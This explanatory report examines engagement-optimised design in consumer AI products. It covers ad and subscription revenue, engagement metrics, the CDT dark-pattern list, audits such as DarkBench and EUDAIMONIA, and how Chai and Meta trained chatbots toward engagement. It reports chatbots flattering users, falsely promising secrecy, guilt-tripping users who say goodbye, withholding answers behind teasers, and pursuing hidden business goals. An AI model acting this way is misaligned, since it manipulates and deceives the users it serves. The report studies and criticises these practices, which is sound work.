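# Engagement-optimised design in AI products and its effect on trust in information

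## Attention, engagement and the terms used for manipulative design

Engagement-optimised design is the practice of building and adjusting a product so that people use it more. Engagement means measured use, such as days active, messages sent or minutes spent. Makers of social media and mobile games have worked this way for years, and critics now say that makers of consumer AI do the same. Their criticism covers general-purpose assistants, which are chatbots sold for many tasks (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude); companion apps, which offer an AI character for friendship, romance or support (Replika, Character.AI); and feeds of AI-generated pictures and videos.

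The complaint contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is about users, and holds that some features may keep them longer than they wish or make them dependent. The second is about information, and holds that a system tuned to keep people talking may tell them what they like to hear, and so change what they believe and whom they trust.

### Why attention has a price

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, set out the basic argument in a 1971 essay, from which Conversable Economist (2015) reprints long extracts. He argued that information uses up attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and people have to ration the attention they have left.

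Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. Under the test he proposed for information systems, a system saves people attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces, that is, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks".

Simon was thinking of managers and their reports rather than advertising, but if attention is scarce and many suppliers want it, anyone who holds people's attention can sell access to it.

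### How consumer AI products earn money

A company can turn attention into income in several ways, and each gives it a reason to want something slightly different from the user.

Advertising most directly links the time people spend with a product to the money it makes. When ads came to ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, they were priced at $60 per thousand views, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and an advertiser had to commit at least $200,000. When advertisers pay per view, a user who sends more messages creates more places to put an ad, whether or not the messages help the user. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August most campaigns paid per click or set their bids to obtain an outcome such as a purchase. This loosens the link between time and money, because one message about which mattress to buy may be worth much more to an advertiser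 who pays for clicks than an hour of idle chat.

A subscription brings in the same sum whether the customer chats for five minutes a month or fifty hours. The seller needs the customer to renew, so it tracks retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. Very heavy use is a burden because the company pays for computing each time the model writes a reply, whereas serving one more post costs a social network far less. Heavy use by free users does help the company, though, because those who keep hitting the message limit have a reason to pay. ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan, Go, costs $8 a month and allows ten times as many messages as a free account (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

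In-app purchases are small payments inside an app that is otherwise free or cheap, such as for new clothes for a companion character or extra messages. Mobile games made the model familiar. The company earns money when users want something enough to buy it, which happens more often when they spend more time in the app.

OpenAI earns revenue from subscriptions, from access sold to businesses and developers, and from ads, which it shows on its Free and Go plans but not on its more expensive ones. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out this advertising policy in January. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, reports that the ads reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion in under 200 days and that 100,000 advertisers had signed up by October.

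That is less than it sounds. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in August, as The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports, so ads made up roughly a fortieth of it. Consumers had begun the year ahead of business customers by 60 to 40 and had since fallen behind. Spread over ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users, the ads come to about a dollar per person per year, against $96 from a Go subscriber. (The average is crude, since subscribers on the dearer plans see no ads and many countries had none yet.)

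The great majority of ChatGPT's weekly users in August 2026 paid nothing, according to 李 in *ChatGPT广告业务年化营收破10亿美元，OpenAI再添变现引擎*. OpenAI earns money directly from these users only through ads.

Google seems to be heading the same way. Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that the company has tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, and is hiring an engineering director to develop them for the Gemini app. Anthropic, which is strongest in sales to businesses, markets Claude as ad-free and, according to 李, used a Super Bowl commercial to attack OpenAI's decision to show ads.

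One of OpenAI's January principles is "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes the company as saying it wants people to use the product only when it helps them. This commitment is welcome but narrow, because it covers only time spent. A company could keep it and still work hard to raise the number of days on which people return, and outsiders cannot see which measures its product teams use from week to week.

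### What engagement measures count

The most widely published measure is active users. Daily active users are the number of different people who use a product on a given day, and companies also report weekly and monthly versions. *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026. OpenAI counts more than 1 billion *weekly* users of ChatGPT. These figures describe quite different amounts of use, because someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four.

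Session length is the time between opening a product and leaving it. Retention is the share of users who still use a product after a given period, usually a set number of days. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 300 of them use it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 30%. Chatbots are also measured by conversation length, the number of messages exchanged before the person stops.

None of these numbers measures whether the user benefited. Suppose that 100 people each ask an assistant one question a day, and that each would need ten minutes to find the answer elsewhere. Version A of the assistant gives the full answer in its first reply, while version B spreads the same answer over several replies, each ending with an offer to reveal a little more.

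| Per day, for 100 users | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People using the product | 100 | 100 |
| Messages exchanged | 300 | 600 |
| Minutes spent | 400 | 900 |
| Minutes saved compared with looking elsewhere | 600 | 100 |

A company might compare the versions in an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. It would see messages double and time spent more than double with version B, even though those users learned exactly the same things and lost five minutes each. They might not leave, because version B still beats the alternative by one minute. Retention could therefore hold steady after most of the benefit had gone.

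Messages could also double because version B's answers were so good that people went on to ask things they really wanted to know. A rise in engagement therefore shows neither harm nor benefit, and someone has to measure the benefit separately.

### Dark patterns and addictive design

Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" on 28 July 2010, when he registered a website under that name to catalogue deceptive interfaces and name and shame the companies behind them. Typical entries include a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to a purchase and a subscription that starts with one click but can only be cancelled by post. Another is "confirmshaming", where the button for declining an offer reads something like "No thanks, I prefer to pay full price".

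Brignull was first concerned with trickery. The term "dark pattern" is now commonly used more widely, for any design choice that steers users against their own interests or intentions through deception, pressure or the exploitation of known biases. An attention-capture pattern is a dark pattern that leads users to spend more time or visit more often than they intended. It is harder to identify than the older kind because the loss doesn't appear on a bill, as a £20 charge for unwanted insurance would, and a user who loses forty minutes may not agree that anything was lost.

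The idea that a design can itself be addictive owes much to *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's study of machine gambling in Las Vegas. Heavy gamblers described to her a "zone" in which they lost awareness of time, money and their surroundings. Many played to stay in it, and valued a win mostly because it paid for more play. Schüll traced how manufacturers refined the machines to sustain this state by making play faster and reducing interruptions. The industry measured success by "time on device", meaning session length.

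Her ethnographic evidence describes well how the most absorbed players experience the machines, but it does not show how many players end up that way. Slot machines also differ from chatbots in taking money at each press. Her work therefore offers a hypothesis that studies of chatbots would need to test, which is that dependence can grow out of the fit between a person and a design as well as from a weakness in the person.

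### Persuasion, manipulation, habit and addiction

Arguments about engagement often fail to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion gives people reasons they can examine, while manipulation influences them by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. For example, a language-learning app with a cartoon tutor might tell a user, "You wanted to practise every day, and today's lesson is still open." This is persuasion because it is true and appeals to the user's own aim. "Your tutor will be heartbroken if you leave" is manipulation because the tutor has no feelings to hurt and the message relies on guilt.

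Discussing information overload, Simon observed that some people talk faster than their listeners can think, so the listeners find the hole in the argument only the next day. He had learned a rule from his father for this: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." The delay gives people time to think, and much manipulative design works by removing it. The line between persuasion and manipulation is not sharp, because giving someone a true reason with false urgency involves some of both.

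A habit is behaviour that a cue sets off with little deliberation, such as brushing one's teeth or checking a weather app every morning because it is usually right. Companies like habits because they raise retention, but a habit may also suit the user.

Addiction is a clinical term that implies loss of control and continued use in spite of harm, and whether it fits any use of chatbots is disputed. "Problematic use" means use that a person struggles to control and that harms other parts of their life, without settling whether it is an addiction. The term describes the effect on the user, whereas "manipulation" describes how a product influences people, and either can occur without the other. For example, a pre-ticked box can trick someone who never visits the site again, and a lonely person can lose control over their use of an entirely honest chatbot.

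### How a chatbot differs from a feed

Most research on engagement concerns social media feeds, which rank posts made by other people. The software predicts which posts will hold a given user's attention and puts them near the top, but it doesn't change the posts themselves, and thousands of other users may see the same ones.

Because a chatbot writes its own content, tuning it for engagement can change how warm, confident and accurate the text is, whereas tuning a feed changes which articles a reader sees. A chatbot also writes for one person at a time, and normally only that person sees what it wrote in a private conversation. When a misleading post spreads on a social network, other users and journalists can find it and object.

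People also tell a chatbot outright what they are trying to do and what is holding them back, whereas a feed's operator has to infer their interests from clicks and pauses. OpenAI promotes this to advertisers, saying that its system matches ads to the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, to the user's wider activity in ChatGPT. It says that advertisers do not see private conversations and that ads do not influence answers. According to Horne, the Gemini job listing similarly describes using several messages in a chat to choose a relevant ad. The information that makes a reply useful to a person would also make an appeal to that person effective, and a company cannot easily collect it for only one purpose.

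A chatbot can pass or fail Simon's test, depending on whether it absorbs more information than it produces. One that reduces a 200-page contract to the three clauses a tenant should worry about absorbs far more than it produces. If it then offers, unasked, to compare those clauses with the law in other countries, it starts to use up the attention it saved. AI-made feeds fall between chatbots and ordinary feeds, because software ranks the items, as in any feed, but the company's own model can also produce them.

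### Trust in what?

"Trust" in this debate may mean trust in an AI system, in news organisations, or in information in general, which is a person's confidence that it is possible to find out what is true. If an assistant misstates a newspaper's report and a reader notices, the reader may think less of the assistant, blame the newspaper named beside the error, or decide that nothing they read is reliable. A survey question about one of these reactions does not measure the others.

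More trust is not always better. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the source is. If people come to believe a chatbot more while its accuracy stays the same, their trust may become less warranted.

Company statements usually concern trust in the product. When OpenAI wrote in January that it puts user trust ahead of revenue, it meant users' trust that advertising does not drive ChatGPT's answers and that conversations stay private. In August OpenAI added that its measures of trust had "remained strong" as the ads spread to more countries, but it did not publish the measures. If that is accurate, users went on trusting ChatGPT, but it does not establish whether their trust was justified or whether their trust in newspapers changed. Information integrity is the accuracy, traceability and reliability of the information that a public relies on. Because it is a property of the information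 and not of anyone's attitude, it can decline while trust holds up, for instance when a chatbot's errors are fluent enough that few readers notice them.

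## Which AI design features are called addictive or manipulative, and by what test

In May 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington, published a list of 37 dark patterns that chatbots might contain. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) sorts them into five groups, with examples ranging from plain falsehoods to features that many people would just call friendly.

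### The CDT list

Data and memory exploitation patterns lead people to share more information than they intended. When the researchers told Meta's chatbot they had a secret, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although company staff may read chats. When consulted about furniture for a feng shui room, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, its existing furniture and the budget.

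Informationally misleading design includes Replika's description of itself as "a companion that truly cares". It also includes a ChatGPT reminder to take a break that shows "keep chatting" on a large black button and the option to leave, "This was helpful", in small, plain text. Hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence, are another example.

The smallest group deals directly with engagement. Replika rewards people who log in every day for a week, and ChatGPT sometimes ends an answer with a teaser for the next one. The paper also includes variable rewards, meaning unpredictable replies that bring people back to see what comes next. It explains how a company could make replies more random for this purpose but names no company that has done so.

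The false social and emotional connection group includes characters that claim to have watched a film and describe what they liked about it, flattery, and replies that try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Kindroid, a companion app, set up social media accounts for its characters, where paying users can post. The monetisation group includes blurred "romantic selfies" that Replika sent to a user, who needed a subscription to see them. Replika also advertises that "millions have already met their AI soulmates", above smaller text giving the total number of people who have joined as 10 million.

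Claims about addiction rest mainly on the engagement and false-connection groups. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) also singles out attention-capture patterns and "social dark patterns", which are cues such as cuteness that lead people to think software cares and has intentions. The two groups contain only 11 of the 37 entries on the CDT list, most of which concern privacy, accuracy or money.

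The 37 patterns include some that the researchers did not find in any chatbot. They collected dark patterns that others had described in websites, games, robots and other technology, kept those that could apply to a chatbot, worked out how each might look there, and then searched for examples. (Their summary table has 33 rows, and the total reaches 37 only if double names such as "Auto-play / Infinite Scroll" count as two.) Some examples come from press reports, and others from the researchers' own test prompts, which they call indicative rather than reproducible. They write that they have no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments, and that charging users to avoid a loss, such as the deletion of a companion's memories, has not yet appeared in chatbots.

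Some coverage missed this distinction. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* reported that the researchers "studied how chatbots prey on people's emotions". PulseAugur's *Study finds 37 manipulative design patterns in AI chatbots*, an AI-written summary, described the tactics as "observed in models like ChatGPT, Gemini, and Replika". The CDT report's wording makes this mistake a little easier, because its recommendations refer to "the prevalence of a number of dark patterns", which a literature review cannot establish.

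### Audits of general-purpose models

In *DarkBench*, the best-known automated audit, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral showed six kinds of behaviour. They wrote prompts meant to provoke these behaviours and had language models generate similar ones, for a total of 660. Each model answered every prompt once. Three of the tested models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then judged all the answers, and human experts reviewed samples of the judgements.

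| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | 52% to 94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% | 41% to 97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content on request | 55% | 15% to 86% |
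| Anthropomorphisation | Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 1% to 76% |
| Brand bias | Favouring its maker's products | 29% | 1% to 64% |
| Sycophancy | Even slight dishonesty to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 1% to 32% |

*DarkBench* found dark patterns in 48% of conversations overall, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The researchers wrote the prompts to elicit these patterns, so the rates don't measure how common they are in ordinary use. *AI Watchdog* (2026) nevertheless cites *DarkBench* as evidence that such behaviour is common, reporting dark patterns in about half of conversations without mentioning how the researchers chose the prompts.

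The category names can also mislead. "User retention" here means talk of friendship, and the researchers did not check whether any user came back. "Harmful generation" is a safety problem, but a chatbot that writes a misleading story on request is hardly manipulating the person who asked for it. Leaving this category out makes little difference, as the average is still 47%. A bigger limitation is that all 14 models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also could not test them with the private instructions that companies add in their consumer products.

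*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, four of them released in September 2026. Its 969 test messages are based on ones that real people typed to ChatGPT. A third keep the original wording, and language models rewrote the rest to make a bad reply more likely while keeping the topic and tone. The researchers checked the replies against nine rules, including one against "engagement hooks", which they define as any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for.

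xAI's Grok-3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, the highest rate of any model. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest, at 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra broke them in 19.2% of checks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed around 60%. In longer conversations that the team kept private, Grok-4.7 broke at least one rule in 39% of cases, compared with 32% for single messages, partly because several replies give a model more chances to break one.

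These rates also come from selected messages. The team's software examined about 561,000 casual English conversations and kept 1,047 in which ChatGPT's reply seemed to break a rule, or roughly one in 540. The software will have missed some, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, Grok-4.7's 13.8% on this benchmark is not the rate at which it breaks rules in everyday chats.

Engagement hooks are also unusually hard to measure automatically. Pairs of people who applied the rule agreed on 19 out of 20 replies. The main AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human verdicts 82.5% of the time, but GPT-5.4 matched them only 57.5% of the time, not far above chance. When the researchers reworded a message while keeping its meaning, the verdict on engagement hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest rate for any rule. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), which tests whether models can recognise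 manipulative text, found that an earlier generation of models was also consistently poor at spotting patterns that undermine autonomy.

The order of the models is more reliable than the percentages, because three judges from different companies ranked the models almost identically. *CogManip* (2026) also found large differences among 13 models. It used 1,000 multi-turn scenarios and 15 manipulation strategies, but a language model played the user.

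### Four tests for manipulation

In each of these audits, a judge checks for behaviours that someone has listed as forbidden. This method doesn't establish why a behaviour should be on the list. People variously appeal to the designer's intent, deception, what users think on reflection, or measured harm, and these criteria often lead to different conclusions.

Intent was central to the older idea of a dark pattern, such as an insurance box that a designer had deliberately pre-ticked. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition by the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz in which designers "knowingly confuse users".

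Training adjusts a chatbot until its answers score well, so it can develop a habit such as flattery because the people rating the answers liked it. The engineers may have asked only for helpful answers, and possibly no one decided on the flattery. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but their audit cannot show this. A model may praise its maker because the company trained it to, or because its training text was full of such praise. The bias looks modest in newer models. *Value Leakage* (2026) found a small preference for Anthropic in Claude models, almost none for OpenAI in GPT models, and a weak bias against Google in Gemini models.

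Joshi and colleagues reply that dark patterns differ from one platform to another, which suggests that companies' choices matter even when no designer meant to deceive. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) provides some support for this. It put models under social pressure, for example from a user who begged for a backdated doctor's note. Several habits in how the models resisted or gave in varied with the company that built them, and release date did not explain the pattern. This shows that companies influence these habits, but not that they intend them, since a company can end up with a clingy chatbot through choices it made for other reasons.

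Intent becomes easier to establish after training. A company that measures a model's habit, learns that it keeps people talking and releases the model anyway has chosen to keep the habit, whatever first produced it. Sometimes someone even writes the aim down. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) deals with businesses that give their customer-facing assistants a hidden goal. In these cases someone intended the manipulation, although an outside auditor usually sees only the assistant's advice and has to infer the instruction from it.

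Deception is simpler to check because it requires only a false statement or a misleading impression. Meta's chatbot fails this test by promising secrecy, whatever its designers intended. However, the test misses features whose purpose is obvious, such as a login streak, which may still bring someone back on an evening when they would rather have read a book. The test can also be too broad. If every false statement counts, a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong has manipulated the user, which is one reason to doubt that hallucinations belong on the CDT list.

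A third approach asks whether users would object once they understood what the feature was doing. It respects the fact that people want different things, including romantic role-play with software. Shi and colleagues came some way towards applying it by showing 34 adults 11 pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one containing a dark pattern, and asking whether anything felt manipulative. Thirty-one objected to unrequested product recommendations, but only 19 to padding that dragged out an answer and 17 to excessive flattery. (The paper gives two overall recognition rates that do not match, 83% of all cases and about 7.5 patterns out of 11, so the separate counts are safer.)

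The participants were all under 30, and they judged invented scenarios rather than their own past chats. The question probably also put them on their guard, so people may notice less in daily life. In one scenario, a chatbot congratulated a user for stopping their medication, and a participant found the reply "heart-warming". Others recognised a pattern but preferred it anyway because it was comforting or entertaining. *AI Watchdog* notes that even a clear objection may not protect anyone, because people in earlier research who identified manipulative design still reported that it influenced them.

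Testing for measured harm takes much longer and answers a slightly different question, though it would seem to avoid these arguments about minds and motives. A trick that wastes two minutes of a million people's time may never show up in a study of wellbeing. Huang and colleagues say that they measure precursors of harm, and that measuring harm itself would mean observing users over time. They defend acting sooner by arguing that companies commonly recall other consumer products after only a few deaths. Attorneys working on court cases over young chatbot users' deaths helped shape the researchers' rules. These attorneys have relevant experience but are not a neutral source.

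The user's informed judgement is the best test for attention-capture patterns, because their definition depends on what the user intended. Deception is the more practical test for an outsider, who can compare a chatbot's promise with the company's privacy policy in an afternoon.

### Two hard cases

Memory of past chats can help users. If someone tells an assistant that her son is allergic to nuts and asks for a birthday cake recipe three months later, an assistant that remembers can leave out the almonds, saving her some trouble and possibly a trip to hospital. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes earlier research which found that users liked it when a chatbot remembered a health complaint and asked about it later.

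Suppose she also mentioned in March that evenings have felt empty since her divorce. One night in June she says she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it remembers how lonely the evenings get and asks whether she would like to talk a little longer. Both replies use an accurate memory, but the first helps with something she asked for, while the second uses something she disclosed for another reason to work against what she has just decided. Joshi and colleagues list this kind of appeal as emotional manipulation through hyper-personalisation.

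*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends that designers let users decide what a companion app remembers and avoid using memory to "manufacture exclusivity or dependency". Participants in the study by Shi and colleagues found it intrusive when a chatbot drew personal inferences from earlier remarks, and one complained that it was "knowing too much detail".

The more an assistant knows about someone, the more they lose by switching to a competitor, so even helpful memory raises retention, an effect that can't be seen in any single reply. I don't think this makes memory manipulative in itself, but a company can trap users by making their history hard to take elsewhere. The CDT report recommends letting users review, restrict, export and delete their data. Export matters most here because it lets people keep the benefit of the memory if they leave.

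A chatbot's questions are harder to judge, because the same question can clarify a request or prolong a conversation. If a parent asks how much of a medicine to give, the assistant needs to know the child's weight before it can answer safely. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) counts clarifying questions in a model's favour. The models it tested scored 24% on average for asking them, though some of the newest at the time reached 62% to 81%. Yet Joshi and colleagues use the questions about room size and budget as an example of "privacy Zuckering", a term for getting people to share more than they intended. They concede that such questions can be helpful and say their concern is persistent questioning.

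An assistant has less reason to ask another question once it has answered. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companion-like behaviour, classifies a strategy as retention if it keeps the user engaged beyond a direct answer or an immediate need for clarification. This rule is clear but too strict for some tasks. Someone who asks how to recover a deposit from a landlord may well want an offer to draft the letter. The offer is useful if it advances the person's task and they can ignore it without missing part of the answer. An assistant that adds an offer to every reply, even after the person says "thanks, that's all", is not responding to what the person needs.

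Teasers are easier to condemn. "If you want, I'll tell you what it is" holds back something that belonged in the answer and makes the user send another message to get it, like the version of an assistant that spread one answer over several replies. It may also be deceptive in a way peculiar to chatbots, because a model produces its text as it goes and may advertise a surprising fact before it has come up with one.

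Accepted offers and successful teasers both lead to more messages. To tell them apart, a company could remove the closing questions for a random group of users and check whether those users finish their tasks as often and as quickly as other users.

### Do the lists condemn ordinary usability?

Much of what these lists describe is also ordinary good design, such as reducing friction, choosing sensible defaults, making products pleasant to look at and anticipating the next step. A document published by ACM, the Dutch consumer and competition regulator, includes the best-known argument for defaults, which is that more workers save for retirement when they are enrolled in a savings plan unless they opt out. That default steers people too, so steering alone can't be what makes a design a dark pattern.

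Some of the entries look strained. When the CDT researchers asked ChatGPT to help them make sense of lab results, it offered to interpret the report if they shared it, and advised them to leave out their name and ID number. The researchers classify this as "safety blackmail", but a patient might see it as the help they asked for. Huang and colleagues mark a chatbot down for saying "we" in a way that includes it among humans, which may mislead a few people, but many others will take it as a figure of speech.

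Defenders of the lists have several answers. Joshi and colleagues regard only some of their 37 patterns as wrong in any setting: playing on emotions, targeting vulnerable users and sneaky purchases. They accept that users may want some of the others, and that many become worrying mainly in combination. A cute avatar, for example, is fairly harmless until the company uses people's attachment to it to sell upgrades. Huang and colleagues present their rules as defaults that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play. People's near-perfect agreement on engagement hooks also suggests that the category is not just a matter of taste, although people can agree that a reply breaks a rule without agreeing that the rule is good.

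A default can also be judged by whose interest it serves. Automatic enrolment helps workers do something that many of them want to do but keep putting off, whereas a large "keep chatting" button on a reminder to take a break works against the reminder's purpose. The objection is therefore a reason not to assume that a chatbot with twelve of the listed dark patterns is worse than one with six. It is a much weaker reason to drop particular entries from the lists, and no reason to drop false promises to keep a secret.

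## How user engagement becomes a training target

A company can favour engagement when it decides what to reward in training and when it chooses which version of a chatbot to release. Companies seldom publish the details of these decisions, but the makers of two character apps have, and OpenAI has published an account of a ChatGPT update that went badly wrong.

### Chai's reward for writing back

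Chai is an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the app's maker set out to keep users for longer. Paying people to rate how engaging the replies were would have been slow and expensive, so the team looked at what users did next. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it, and unengaging otherwise.

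The team used these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses by predicting which ones people will prefer. This one predicted whether the user would write back. The chatbot, itself unchanged, then drafted several replies to each message, four in the early tests, and the app showed the user only the draft with the highest score.

In A/B tests, this selection made conversations up to 70% longer. In a test that followed new users for thirty days, retention rose by more than 30% in relative terms, such as from 10% of users to 13%. The gain in conversation length grew by a roughly equal amount with each tenfold increase in training data, and it had not levelled off at 24 million examples.

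Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they enjoy the replies. This is surely often true, but the simplest labels mark the last reply in every conversation as a failure. If a user says it is late and the chatbot answers "Sleep well", that will probably be the last message of the evening, so the reward model would learn to score it badly. If the chatbot instead tried to keep the user there with "Wait, there's something I never told you", that would count as a success whenever the user replied.

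### How Meta trained its characters

Meta lets people create and share AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company improved the model behind these characters over 15 versions, eight of which it released after the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was "improving user engagement breadth and depth".

Training adjusts a model in very small steps, and each step requires an estimate of whether a slightly different reply would have been better. Knowing whether someone opened Instagram on Thursday doesn't provide that estimate for a reply they received on Monday. The team therefore built reward models as a stand-in for engagement and repeated the same cycle for each version.

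The cycle began with conversations from live traffic. Software filtered out messages that raised privacy or safety problems, removed near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Trained annotators then read a character's description and the conversation so far, and ranked two possible replies by how engaging they were. In some sessions, the annotators chatted with the character. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies.

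The main reward model learned from these rankings by a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score *r*, and training reduces the following loss, a number that is large when the scores disagree with the annotator:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the character's instructions and the conversation so far, *y*<sub>c</sub> is the reply the annotator chose and *y*<sub>r</sub> is the one they rejected. The function σ converts the difference between the two replies' scores into a probability that the annotator would choose *y*<sub>c</sub>. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13, but if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training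 on many thousands of such pairs raises the scores of the kinds of replies annotators tend to find engaging.

The team used the scores twice. First, its models drafted several replies to real users' messages, and the team kept the best draft as a training example if its score passed a threshold. It trained Meta's Llama 3.1 model on these examples, along with safety data and other material. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. This stage optimised one reply at a time rather than planning whole conversations.

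Finally, the team ran a seven-day A/B test, usually giving the new version to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%.

Users' behaviour influenced this process less directly than it did at Chai, because the main reward came from annotators' judgements. The team also trained models to predict five user behaviours and found two predictions reliable enough to use: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and whether they would give a thumbs-up. These predictions helped to rank the drafts that became training examples, but the team decided against using them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

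People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters are saying thank you and good night, so a model trained to get more thumbs-up becomes more flattering. People also tend to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so this training favours long answers over useful questions.

The annotators had to pick the more engaging reply, and the A/B tests judged each version by how much people used it, though Meta did not simply reward its characters for keeping people on the app.

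### What the A/B tests measured

Engagement breadth is the share of days on which the average user was active. For a group of *n* users over *D* days, with *Y* equal to 1 if user *i* was active on day *d* and 0 otherwise, it is:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d}\right)$$

Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. If *S* is a user's total use during the week, such as the number of messages sent, and *A* is 1 for anyone whose total is above zero, then:

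$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}, \qquad \text{lift} = 100 \times \left(\frac{\text{test group}}{\text{control group}} - 1\right)$$

If users in the control group are active on 20% of days and those in the test group on 21.76%, the lift in breadth is 100 × (21.76 / 20 − 1), or 8.8%. Over a week, users would average 1.40 active days in the control group and 1.52 in the test group.

Depth is harder to interpret because it leaves out people who never use the product. If ten people each send 50 messages, depth is 50. If a better version attracts two more people who send five messages each, depth falls to 42.5, even though the original ten still send 50 each.

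The table shows the results for the eight versions after launch. The win rates show how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's, first on users' conversations and then on internal testers'.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September 2024) | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
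| 10 (September 2024) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October 2024) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November 2024) | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February 2025) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March 2025) | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The two headline gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, come from different versions. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions raised both measures, but by their figures only six did, because breadth fell in version 8 and depth fell in version 12. The breadth gains were statistically significant in five of the eight tests. The tests are still strong evidence that a company can raise engagement by changing how a chatbot writes, because they were randomised and run in the real product. They can't show whether the gains last once a new version is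 no longer novel.

Some of the gains came from new features. Drawing pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. In version 10, the model began sending unrequested pictures when it predicted they would enrich the chat. The team calls this the main reason for that version's further 2.1% gain.

The published averages also do not show which users are responding. Breadth would rise by 2% whether everyone came back slightly more often or two users in every 100 doubled their active days and the rest changed nothing. The second pattern would be much more worrying.

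### Version 12 and the limits of a reward model

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on users' conversations, yet people who received it used the product slightly less. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation. A reward model only estimates what annotators would choose, so it scores some replies highly by mistake, and reinforcement learning finds those replies along with the good ones. The harder the training pushes for a better score, the more of these mistakes the chatbot learns.

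Meta's reward models often disagreed with annotators. The latest one in the team's comparison agreed with them about 75% of the time on recorded conversations and 65% on live chats, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier models did little better than guessing on live chats that annotators judged later.

The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The table only partly supports this rule, because versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% and did well. (Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1%.) Version 12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, which suggests that training had fitted the quirks of one set of conversations. With only one clear failure, it is hard to say whether a high win rate or a large gap is the better warning sign.

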